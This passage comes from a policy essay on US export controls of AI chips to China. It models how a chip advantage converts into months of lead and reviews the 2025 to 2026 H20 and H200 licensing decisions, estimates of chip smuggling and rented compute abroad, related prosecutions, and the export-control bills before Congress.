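Even if chips matter, a shortage has to translate into some number of months before anyone can use that time for safety. A simple model can illustrate the conversion, but it is not a forecast.

Call a developer's computing power, multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, its effective compute. Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor G each year, and that the follower has equally good methods, grows at the same rate and always has 1/R as much hardware. The follower then stands where the leader stood L years ago, and L is the time in which the leader grew by a factor of R. So G^L = R, and

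L = ln R / ln G

where ln is the natural logarithm. With R = 10 and G = 20, the lag is 2.30 / 3.00 = 0.77 years, or about nine months. A G of 20 could come from five times as much computation and four times as much efficiency each year.

Published growth rates give somewhat lower values of G. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year. Multiplying these rates by Amodei's fourfold decline in cost gives G values of 10 and 16. This probably counts some hardware improvement twice, which makes G too high and the lag too short. The table also includes a slower case, which uses Amodei's 2020 figure for algorithms alone, and a much faster one that exceeds every published rate.

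| Growth of effective compute per year (G) | Lag if R = 5 | Lag if R = 10 | Lag if R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (chip sales × 1.68) | 13 months | 19 months | 25 months |
| 10 (chip sales × 4) | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 16 (OpenAI's compute × 4) | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 20 | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 100 (hypothetical) | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |

The faster AI improves, the shorter the lead a given chip advantage provides. A tenfold advantage gives a one-year lead if effective compute grows tenfold a year, but only six months if it grows a hundredfold. This is awkward for Amodei's plan, because he wanted the lead for the period when AI begins to help build better AI, and progress would presumably speed up then. Liang also told investors that AI can speed up AI research and that progress may become non-linear, according to Momentum Works' *Full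 transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), a translation of an unofficial record. If progress did speed up, the leader would still be just as far ahead in ability, but tests that take a fixed number of weeks would use up more of the lead.

Extra chips also bring diminishing returns, because the lag grows with the logarithm of R. Doubling the American advantage adds 3.6 months to the lag when G is 10 and 2.8 months when G is 20. A two-year lead, as in Amodei's example, requires R to equal G squared, or 100 times China's hardware when G is 10 and 400 times when G is 20.

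DeepSeek allows a rough check. Amodei guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips, which gives a lag of three to four months when G = 20. He thought V3 trailed by more than that, seven to ten months. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is 386,000 H100-equivalents, nearly eight times the 50,000 chips attributed to DeepSeek. A ratio of eight gives a lag of about eight months, within Amodei's range. The match may be a coincidence, since G is adjustable and OpenAI used some of its chips to serve customers. But if the higher ratio is right, DeepSeek was much shorter of chips than Amodei thought, which would support his larger point that chips matter.

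### How much compute each country has

No government publishes a reliable count of the chips available to China, and private estimates differ mainly in what they include. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, estimated how many chips Chinese companies could use, including those bought legally, smuggled, made in China or rented abroad. The median was 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of about 20 million worldwide. Rented chips were the largest and most uncertain part, at about a million. A second ChinaTalk writer separately estimated how much compute Chinese models would need for training and for serving users, and reached nearly the same total. Even so, ChinaTalk claims only order-of-magnitude accuracy.

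Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to Chinese companies and over 70% to five American ones. This count leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where the chips ended up. In October 2026, it estimated that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

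| What the estimate counts | US compute ÷ Chinese compute | Lag if G = 20 | Lag if G = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips each side can use (ChinaTalk) | about 6 | 7 months | 9 months |
| Chips in each country (Epoch AI) | about 7 | 8 months | 10 months |
| Chips each side's companies own (Epoch AI) | about 14 | 11 months | 14 months |

The ratio of 6 counts every chip unavailable to China as American, which slightly overstates the US advantage. Using the two ends of ChinaTalk's range gives a ratio between 3 and 10 and a lag between five and twelve months.

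*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official figure of 788 exaflops at 16-bit precision for June 2025, announced at a Chinese industry conference. That is about as fast as 800,000 H100s. It is far below ChinaTalk's total, but it is from an earlier date and would not normally include chips abroad.

H100-equivalents measure calculating speed, so they describe training better than the running of finished models. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. Yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running models. China's disadvantage in serving users is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

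### What Chinese executives say

Chinese AI executives have mostly said that they are short of chips. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, quotes two of them. Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025 that the most severe problem was a limited supply of graphics cards and computing power, and that tighter controls would widen the gap with the United States "in the short term". Liang said in July 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us", and that the bans on advanced chips were. He also said that the controls forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. With G = 20 in the formula, that penalty converts to three to five and a half months.

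The July 2026 minutes are more specific. Zhang reports that Liang attributed all the differences in talent, model abilities and applications to differences in computing power. DeepSeek believed that it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their compute, and it wanted to cut the gap to three to six months. Having a twentieth of the compute implies a lag of 12 months if G is 20 and 16 months if G is 10, so the two estimates are consistent. If G is 20, reaching the target would require a quarter to a half of the American companies' compute, unless DeepSeek found another way to catch up.

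Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the minutes. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, could not verify the transcript that circulated online. However, their sources said that DeepSeek suspended a second fundraising round partly because Liang was frustrated by reports of what he had told investors, which suggests that at least some of the transcript was real. Liang was raising money, so he had a reason to tell investors that money would close the gap. But admitting dependence on Nvidia is embarrassing in a country whose government wants self-reliance, and he seems to have expected the meeting to stay private.

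Huawei has been more optimistic. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports its August 2025 claim that Chinese chip firms, led by Huawei, had largely overcome the American curbs on computing power. But Huawei sells the replacement chips, so its claim deserves less weight than the complaints of Tencent and DeepSeek, which have to train models on the chips they can get.

### What the formula leaves out

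The formula assumes that the follower needs as much compute for each step as the leader did. A follower can often use less by drafting, which means using the leader's published ideas, methods and model outputs. If drafting made each Chinese chip three times as productive, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about threefold, and the lag at G = 20 would fall from nine months to five. One form of drafting is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has attributed large distillation campaigns to DeepSeek and other Chinese companies. In testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) takes these campaigns seriously but thinks that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent, and he points to original Chinese research on more efficient model designs.

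The formula also leaves out talent and data. In Momentum Works' transcript, Liang says that the post-training gap is mainly in high-quality human-labelled data. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on labelling. He thought that Chinese companies would largely solve the problem within a year, and that neither money nor chips determined how quickly. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the minutes of the same meeting that computing power explains everything. If he was right about data, more Nvidia chips would not have removed the whole lag.

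A country's total is also a poor guide to how its companies divide their chips between research, training and customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve roughly a billion users. If an American company has ten times a Chinese rival's compute but spends half of it on research and training, while the rival spends 80%, the American advantage in developing the next model is about 6 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. The lag at G = 20 then falls from nine months to seven. Dividing a country's chips among more developers lengthens the lag. Liang complained, in Momentum Works' transcript, that China has far too many companies building basic models while the United States has perhaps three, so Chinese resources are spread thin. DeepSeek's share, a twentieth, is much smaller than China's share, a seventh.

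For a defender of export controls, the largest omission is that Chinese companies also have less money, which could explain part of the shortage. Chan notes that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, roughly 4.5 times as much per year. If money alone would have produced a ratio of 4.5, and the controls raised it to between 7 and 14, then the controls are responsible for about two to six months of the lag. That calculation uses only one pair of companies, and Alibaba might have planned to spend more if it could have bought the best chips.

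Allen believes the controls did much more. Without them, he told the senators, the first cluster of a million chips might well have been built in China. On that view, Chinese companies would have matched American ones, and the controls would account for the entire lag of seven to fourteen months. The two views differ over how many chips China would buy if Washington allowed it.

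## Washington bans, then permits, chip sales to China, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 the US government banned sales to China of the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could still lawfully buy. It allowed that chip again in the summer, and in December 2025 it allowed a much stronger one. By May 2026 sellers had applied to ship 3.4 million of the stronger chips and the Commerce Department had approved about 880,000, but none had arrived.

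### The H20, April to October 2025

Amodei had wanted to ban the H20 chip, but until 9 April 2025 Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. That day the government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed one, and published no rule. BIS can use such letters to bind a single seller at once, and can reverse them just as fast.

Nvidia told investors about the change on 15 April and said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on chips it could no longer sell. The new requirement covered any chip that matched the speed of the H20's memory or of its links to other chips.

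The end of the diffusion framework in May removed a limit on the foreign data centres where Chinese companies could rent chips, but it did not change what Nvidia could ship to China.

The H20 ban lasted about three months. On 14 July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales to China. Lawyers doubted that this was legal, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

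Beijing then discouraged the purchases that Washington had just permitted. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. It sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, mostly before the ban, and about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, when licences were available. The later sales added very little to the H20s that Chinese companies already had.

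### The H200, from December 2025

Trump announced on social media on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the US government would take 25%. He excluded Nvidia's two later generations of chips, Blackwell and Rubin.

BIS formalized the decision in a rule in January 2026. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that the rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review and added national security requirements. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, limits that AMD's MI325X also meets. Sellers may ship to China at most half the quantity of a chip that they sell to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips first. Because the chips enter the United States for testing, the government could collect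 its 25% as an import tariff and avoid the legal problems of an export fee.

Nvidia's specifications show how much more the second decision gave away.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance (TPP) | about 2,370 | about 15,800 | about 15,800 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | 4,000 | 3,350 | 4,800 |
| Speed of links to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | 900 |

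The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It reads its memory only 1.2 times as fast as the H20, so it is moderately better for serving users. But it calculates 6.7 times as fast, and calculation speed limits training. A Chinese company training a large model would have needed nearly seven H20s to match the calculation speed of one H200, with extra electricity, space and coordination.

The approved chips therefore amount to at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, about four times the total for all of China's H20s. They would add nearly a third to the 2.8 million that Chinese companies have by ChinaTalk's estimate, and the American advantage would fall from about 6 to 1 to about 4.7 to 1. By the simple formula for converting a chip ratio into a lag, the lead would shrink by a little over a month if effective compute grows twentyfold a year, and by about a month and a half if it grows tenfold.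 If BIS had approved all 3.4 million, the lead would have shrunk by three to four months, or close to half.

A one-month effect is larger than it sounds because it comes from less than six months of licences. It is also a national average, and the chips could help a single company more. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent alone, while DeepSeek had about 20,000, according to an account of its fundraising meeting.

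### What arrived

The public learned the size of the approvals only on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish licensing records. The committee called it the most detailed disclosure in the history of that law in its press release, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The total was 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Besides Tencent, the buyers included Alibaba with 75,000 chips, Baidu with 43,000 and the carmaker BYD with 4,000.

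All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for about 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review, according to Outlook India. Inquisitr reported that the Pentagon listed some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. Commerce said its licensing followed the January rule.

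Few of these chips reached China. Outlook India relays a Reuters report that about ten companies had clearance by May 2026 but none had received a chip. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. In November, Nvidia said that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China (The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*). It still earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

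The delay was due partly to American conditions and partly to Beijing. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had been told to keep the H200 out, and two weeks later that China had cleared a first batch. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes China as having "simultaneously approved and throttled imports" of the chips. Nobody has published figures showing how much of the delay each government caused. From December 2025 Washington was willing to let hundreds of thousands of the chips into China, and the American lead survived partly because China hesitated to accept them.

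### The case for selling

Nvidia and its supporters in the administration argued that sales to China serve American interests better than a ban. They assumed that Chinese companies would buy AI chips from somebody, so if Nvidia could not sell to them, Huawei would. Huawei would then have a large home market to itself, where it could earn money, increase production and improve its chips until it could compete abroad. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, repeated this argument to lawmakers in closed-door testimony on 1 December 2026. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, calls it the strongest argument against tighter controls.

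The case for sales also relies on software. Most AI programmers write for Nvidia's chips using Nvidia's software, and moving their code to Huawei's chips takes time. Chinese engineers who have Nvidia chips therefore have less reason to help make Huawei's usable. Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while keeping the best chips back.

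The other argument, which Huang makes, is that revenue from China pays for American research. He has described China as a $50 billion market. At $20,000 each, the value implied by Amodei's figures for DeepSeek's older chips, the 880,000 approved chips would have brought in about $18 billion, and the government's quarter share would have been over $4 billion. H200s cost more, so the actual sums would have been higher.

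Other technology companies share some of these worries. O'Bagy, who runs federal policy at the industry group TechNet, argues that tighter controls speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency and so become less effective over time.

Nvidia has changed its position when it needed to. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before any went to China. Huang called it "detrimental" to the United States. A year later he told a Senate hearing that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to defeat his bill, and that Huang said he did not recall making the remark.

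### Anthropic's reply

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified at the same Senate hearing as Allen on 2 December 2025, six days before Trump allowed H200 sales to China. Chhabra told the senators that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap. He said that China was ahead in energy, having added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, and strong in talent, and that it "meaningfully lags only on compute". He praised the administration for refusing to sell Blackwell chips and urged it to refuse the H200 as well. He predicted that relaxing the controls would look as foolish in hindsight as admitting China to the World Trade Organization.

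He also answered Lutnick without naming him. He said the only addiction the Chinese Communist Party would accept was other countries' addiction to Chinese technology. In his view, American sales would give China time to fill its gaps in chips and models, as Chinese telecoms companies had filled theirs before they pushed competitors out of the 5G network market.

Events supported Chhabra on this point. Beijing discouraged purchases of both the H20 and the H200, which it would have welcomed if it had been content to depend on Nvidia. Its resistance is also some evidence that the dependence is real, because a government has little reason to resist one that does not exist. But a plan to keep China dependent cannot work if the Chinese government recognises it and limits purchases.

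Huawei's capacity matters just as much, because if Huawei can make relatively few chips, an H200 sold to Tencent adds to China's supply instead of taking an order away from Huawei. Chhabra told the senators that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that their makers probably produced a hundred times as many. For the second figure he cited the congressional testimony of Kessler and Lutnick, whose department oversaw the sales. Feith (2026) testified to the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach seventeen times by 2027.

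Those figures cover only the next year or two, too short a period to test Nvidia's argument about the next ten. A protected market may well make Huawei a serious competitor by 2035, but that would hurt Amodei's plan only if the critical years for AI came that late.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) also objects that the H200 policy increases China's supply of high-end chips and that the new licence conditions are hard to audit and enforce. A buyer can promise not to let the military use its chips, but BIS has few ways to check this once the chips are in China.

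Anthropic has an interest in limiting its Chinese competitors, and it also gains when more of the chip supply stays in the United States, because it needs a great many chips itself. Chhabra pointed out that Anthropic had given up business in September 2025, when it stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by entities in China or other restricted countries. He then asked Congress to consider imposing similar limits on the whole industry, which would have removed the competitive disadvantage the policy created for Anthropic.

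Chhabra asked for policies that would keep the lead "as large" as possible, and did not propose giving up any of it for safety. His closest proposal to what Amodei described in his interview was a voluntary framework among allies, which might begin by urging developers to test models before release and publish the results. Amodei did not propose giving up any of the lead in his public lobbying that autumn either. Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025) reports that he asked officials to focus on export controls, basic guardrails and support for people who lose their jobs. He presented guardrails as a separate request, without saying that the controls would make them possible.

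Amodei linked export controls to AI safety again at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, a week after BIS announced the H200 rule. In his most quoted remark there, made in a Bloomberg interview, he compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He said more about safety on a panel with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, where both men said they would prefer slower progress. Amodei said he could not slow down because rivals abroad were building the same technology at a similar pace and nobody could enforce an agreement with them. If the United States did not sell the chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out.

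This is the 2025 argument with one change. He had told ChinaTalk that American companies would need a law to bind them, but at Davos he suggested that their leaders might agree among themselves instead. He also assumed that banning chip sales would be enough to take China out of the race, which is doubtful because Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad and were only months behind.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

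Between April 2025 and January 2026, the government reversed itself on selling H20 and then H200 chips to China, for reasons that included magnets and revenue and were unrelated to how much time safety work needed. A company that decided in November 2025 to use part of the American lead for safety work would have assumed that its Chinese competitors could not buy H200s, but two weeks later those competitors could apply for them. Washington can stop future shipments, but it cannot recover chips that are already in Chinese data centres.

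Supporters of the controls therefore want to write them into law. A first attempt failed in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The White House was still resisting in 2026. Lawfare reports that the White House's AI adviser criticised the successor bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, although a Republican chairman had led the push for it.

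A scandal at Nvidia changed the politics of chip exports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the New York Times reported in late October on Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer. According to the newspaper, American intelligence officials had concluded she was a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed had already been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board brought him back 11 days later after Trump lobbied its members. Huang has testified that he never believed she was a spy and that Nvidia obeyed the law.

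In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei asked for three laws, which thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* lists as the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts, all to be passed in the defence bill. According to the same commentary, Amodei answered the China objection by saying that the United States had other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The bills were meant to protect that advantage.

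All three had passed their House committees by large bipartisan majorities, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's letter to House leaders, *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese government had objected in July to the plan to put them in the defence bill.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the lawmakers whose consent the bills needed to approve them for the final package. Eastland, who relied on people familiar with the talks, describes their terms:

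- The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also aims to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely, which a Commerce Department rule of 16 November had begun to do.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. In the week of the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking software.
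- The MATCH Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment from allied countries. Negotiators softened it so that companies such as ASML can still service machines in China if they get American permission.

The package included all three of Amodei's requests, but both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures were much more likely to become law in the package than as separate bills.

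Lau and colleagues describe a November draft of the AI OVERWATCH Act that would have permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips to China, while Eastland reports a minimum of 18 months in the version that leaders cleared. Trump had already refused to sell Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would mostly turn his policy into law. The H200 is one generation older and falls outside a ban on Blackwell-class chips. Congress could review and block licences for chips like it, much as it can with arms sales, under a power that PYMNTS describes in the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in January. A president could still try to sell H200s, but he would have to do so publicly and give Congress time to object.

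If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, the minimum ban on Blackwell sales would run until about June 2028. That would cover 2027, the later of the two years Amodei had called most likely to matter, but it would end well before 2030, the latest year he had given.

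## Smuggled chips and computers rented abroad, 2023 to 2026

The bills before Congress deal mainly with lawful sales, but Chinese companies have also obtained American chips by smuggling them and by renting them in other countries. Amodei predicted in 2025 that the controls would not stop a Chinese company from smuggling in a few tens of thousands of chips but could stop one from getting a million. The most detailed estimate since then is that smugglers moved about 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025, for many different buyers. Chinese companies probably got even more computing power by renting American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia and elsewhere.

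### How many chips smugglers moved

In 2023 *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that smuggling was happening "to a limited extent" and might grow as Chinese demand rose. It grew soon after the United States tightened its rules that October. Allen told a House committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before then, but that large operations were moving H100s by early 2024, according to his industry sources. In mid-2024 journalists at The Information interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each of which had evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

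In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024. It multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave a median of about 140,000 chips and a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. As a check, CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they do not have, and several can advertise the same chips.

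The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that smugglers had sold more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in China in about three months, while the H20 ban was in force. More than half were B200s, from the Blackwell generation that Trump later refused to sell to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that this sum bought roughly 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's own estimate, from April 2026, is the most thorough. Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and find a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends. At the supply end, it added up public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to allow for possible false accusations and undelivered chips, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess, based partly on detection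 rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The result was a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI used CNAS's method to estimate smuggling from the buying end. It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, most of them handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added an amount for buyers who import chips directly. This gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining the two estimates produced a median of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly what xAI, one of the leading American developers, had at the time.

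The two ends agree fairly well, but they draw on some of the same newspaper investigations, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Nobody has observed the detection rate, and lowering the assumed rate from 80% to 10% multiplies the supply-end total by eight. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged computing power, and neither had been through a trial when Epoch AI published.

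Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 100,000 chips. Some of it may not reflect smuggling, because customs offices do not always record the same country for the same goods, but the gap is about as large as expected if the larger estimates are right.

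| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Financial Times, converted by Epoch AI | April to July 2025 | 24,000 | 44,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

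Amodei's prediction has held up for single buyers. The largest diversion that prosecutors have alleged involved about 80,000 chips, which is more than he expected but far fewer than a million. Brokers then passed the servers on. The prediction looks weaker for China as a whole, since Epoch AI's median estimate is almost half a million chips and the top of its range is just above a million.

The sums of money also cast doubt on Amodei's view that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. The four largest allegations imply prices of $25,000 to $34,000 a chip, so 466,000 chips would have cost $12 billion to $16 billion. Public allegations cover about a third as many chips, so smugglers did not hide all of this trade, but investigators mostly found out after the chips had gone. If smuggling continued at its 2025 pace, the total would pass a million chips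 towards the end of 2027, within the period Amodei thought most important. Epoch AI does not predict this, because looser export rules and the recent break-up of several large networks may reduce the flow.

### The prosecutions

American prosecutors have brought cases of very different sizes:

| Case | Quantity or value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro staff | about 80,000 chips, $2.5 billion (alleged) | three men indicted in 2026 |
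| Earthmade Computer | more than $300 million of servers (alleged) | owner arrested on 1 October 2026 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | plea deal |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 H100s (alleged) | two people charged in August 2025 |

Super Micro builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors allege that its staff steered $2.5 billion of servers to a company that could not have stored or used them all, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million of these servers in China, all from April and May 2025. Epoch AI reads other passages to mean that at least half of the total reached China. The true share could therefore be anywhere from a fifth to nearly all.

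Epoch AI's estimate predates the Earthmade indictment and does not include it. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), an engineering paper about locating chips, summarises the charges. The owner of Earthmade, a Californian server business, allegedly sent A100s, H100s and powerful gaming cards to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false paperwork about who would use them. If the allegation is true, Earthmade alone moved almost a third as much, by value, as the Financial Times counted during the H20 ban.

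The ALX case involved far fewer chips, but prosecutors say the exports went on for nearly three years, from October 2022, the month the controls began, until July 2025. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that investigators pieced these cases together from shipping and payment records months or years later.

### Anthropic and Nvidia dispute the scale

Anthropic and Nvidia had argued publicly about smuggling in the spring of 2025, before most of this evidence came out. In a statement supporting the diffusion framework, Anthropic wrote that documented cases involved hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, and that smugglers had hidden processors in a fake pregnancy belly and packed others with live lobsters. Nvidia called these "tall tales" and said that American firms should concentrate on innovation. It also said there was "no evidence of chip diversion". Tom's Hardware contrasted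 that claim with the healthy black market in China.

Nvidia had a point about the lobsters, since its AI servers are large and heavy, and in the big cases smugglers sent whole servers by ordinary freight with false documents. But Anthropic was right on the main question, and its figure now looks too low by a factor of ten or more. Nvidia had as much of a stake in the question as Anthropic, because it earned money on the chips whoever ended up with them, and admitting to large-scale smuggling would have strengthened the case for tracking its products.

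The law also gives sellers little reason to investigate their resellers closely. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a distributor resells their goods, unless they knew that the reseller meant to divert the goods. A seller must ask questions when it sees suspicious signs, and it may not deliberately avoid finding out about diversion. But it is difficult to prove what a company knew when several resellers stand between it and the smuggler.

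### Why renting chips abroad was lawful

For years BIS did not stop Chinese customers from renting computers abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes BIS guidance that computing services fall outside the export rules because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology.

The October 2023 rule made the position less clear. Its worldwide licence requirement applied to chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether a chip was "for" a company that only rented time on it. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and companies there built data centres to sell computing power to China.

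Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune (2025). They planned to train models there on servers with Nvidia chips and take the finished models home. Tom's Hardware adds that their company had earlier rented servers through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore tightened its checks, the data centre asked the Chinese company to register a company in Malaysia instead. Amodei had already conceded that cutting off a customer does not recover a finished model.

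ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million rented H100-equivalents is higher than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips. Renting thus made available roughly the million chips that Amodei thought smugglers could not deliver, though many separate customers shared them.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company whose former executive was at the centre of the Nvidia scandal, openly bought chips, put them in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere, and sold computing power to Chinese companies. This way of doing business makes renting and smuggling hard to tell apart. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, cites press reports that Megaspeed was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, importing $4.6 billion worth from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS also found a network of owners who may have ties to China.

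Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling because some of the chips it imported are unaccounted for. According to the Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI used, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued equipment equal to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 equal about 111,000 H100s in computing power. They could be in storage, in transit or in China, and Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China. This uncertainty affects about two-fifths of the computing power in its list of allegations.

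When Huang resigned in November 2026, The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* reported that Beijing denied Megaspeed's former executive was a spy. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that national security or its own secrets had been compromised, but neither statement is about the missing chips.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

Four days after Huang's resignation, BIS released a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November. BIS has to enforce the rule, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen this happen. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign of disagreement inside the government about whether to issue the rule.

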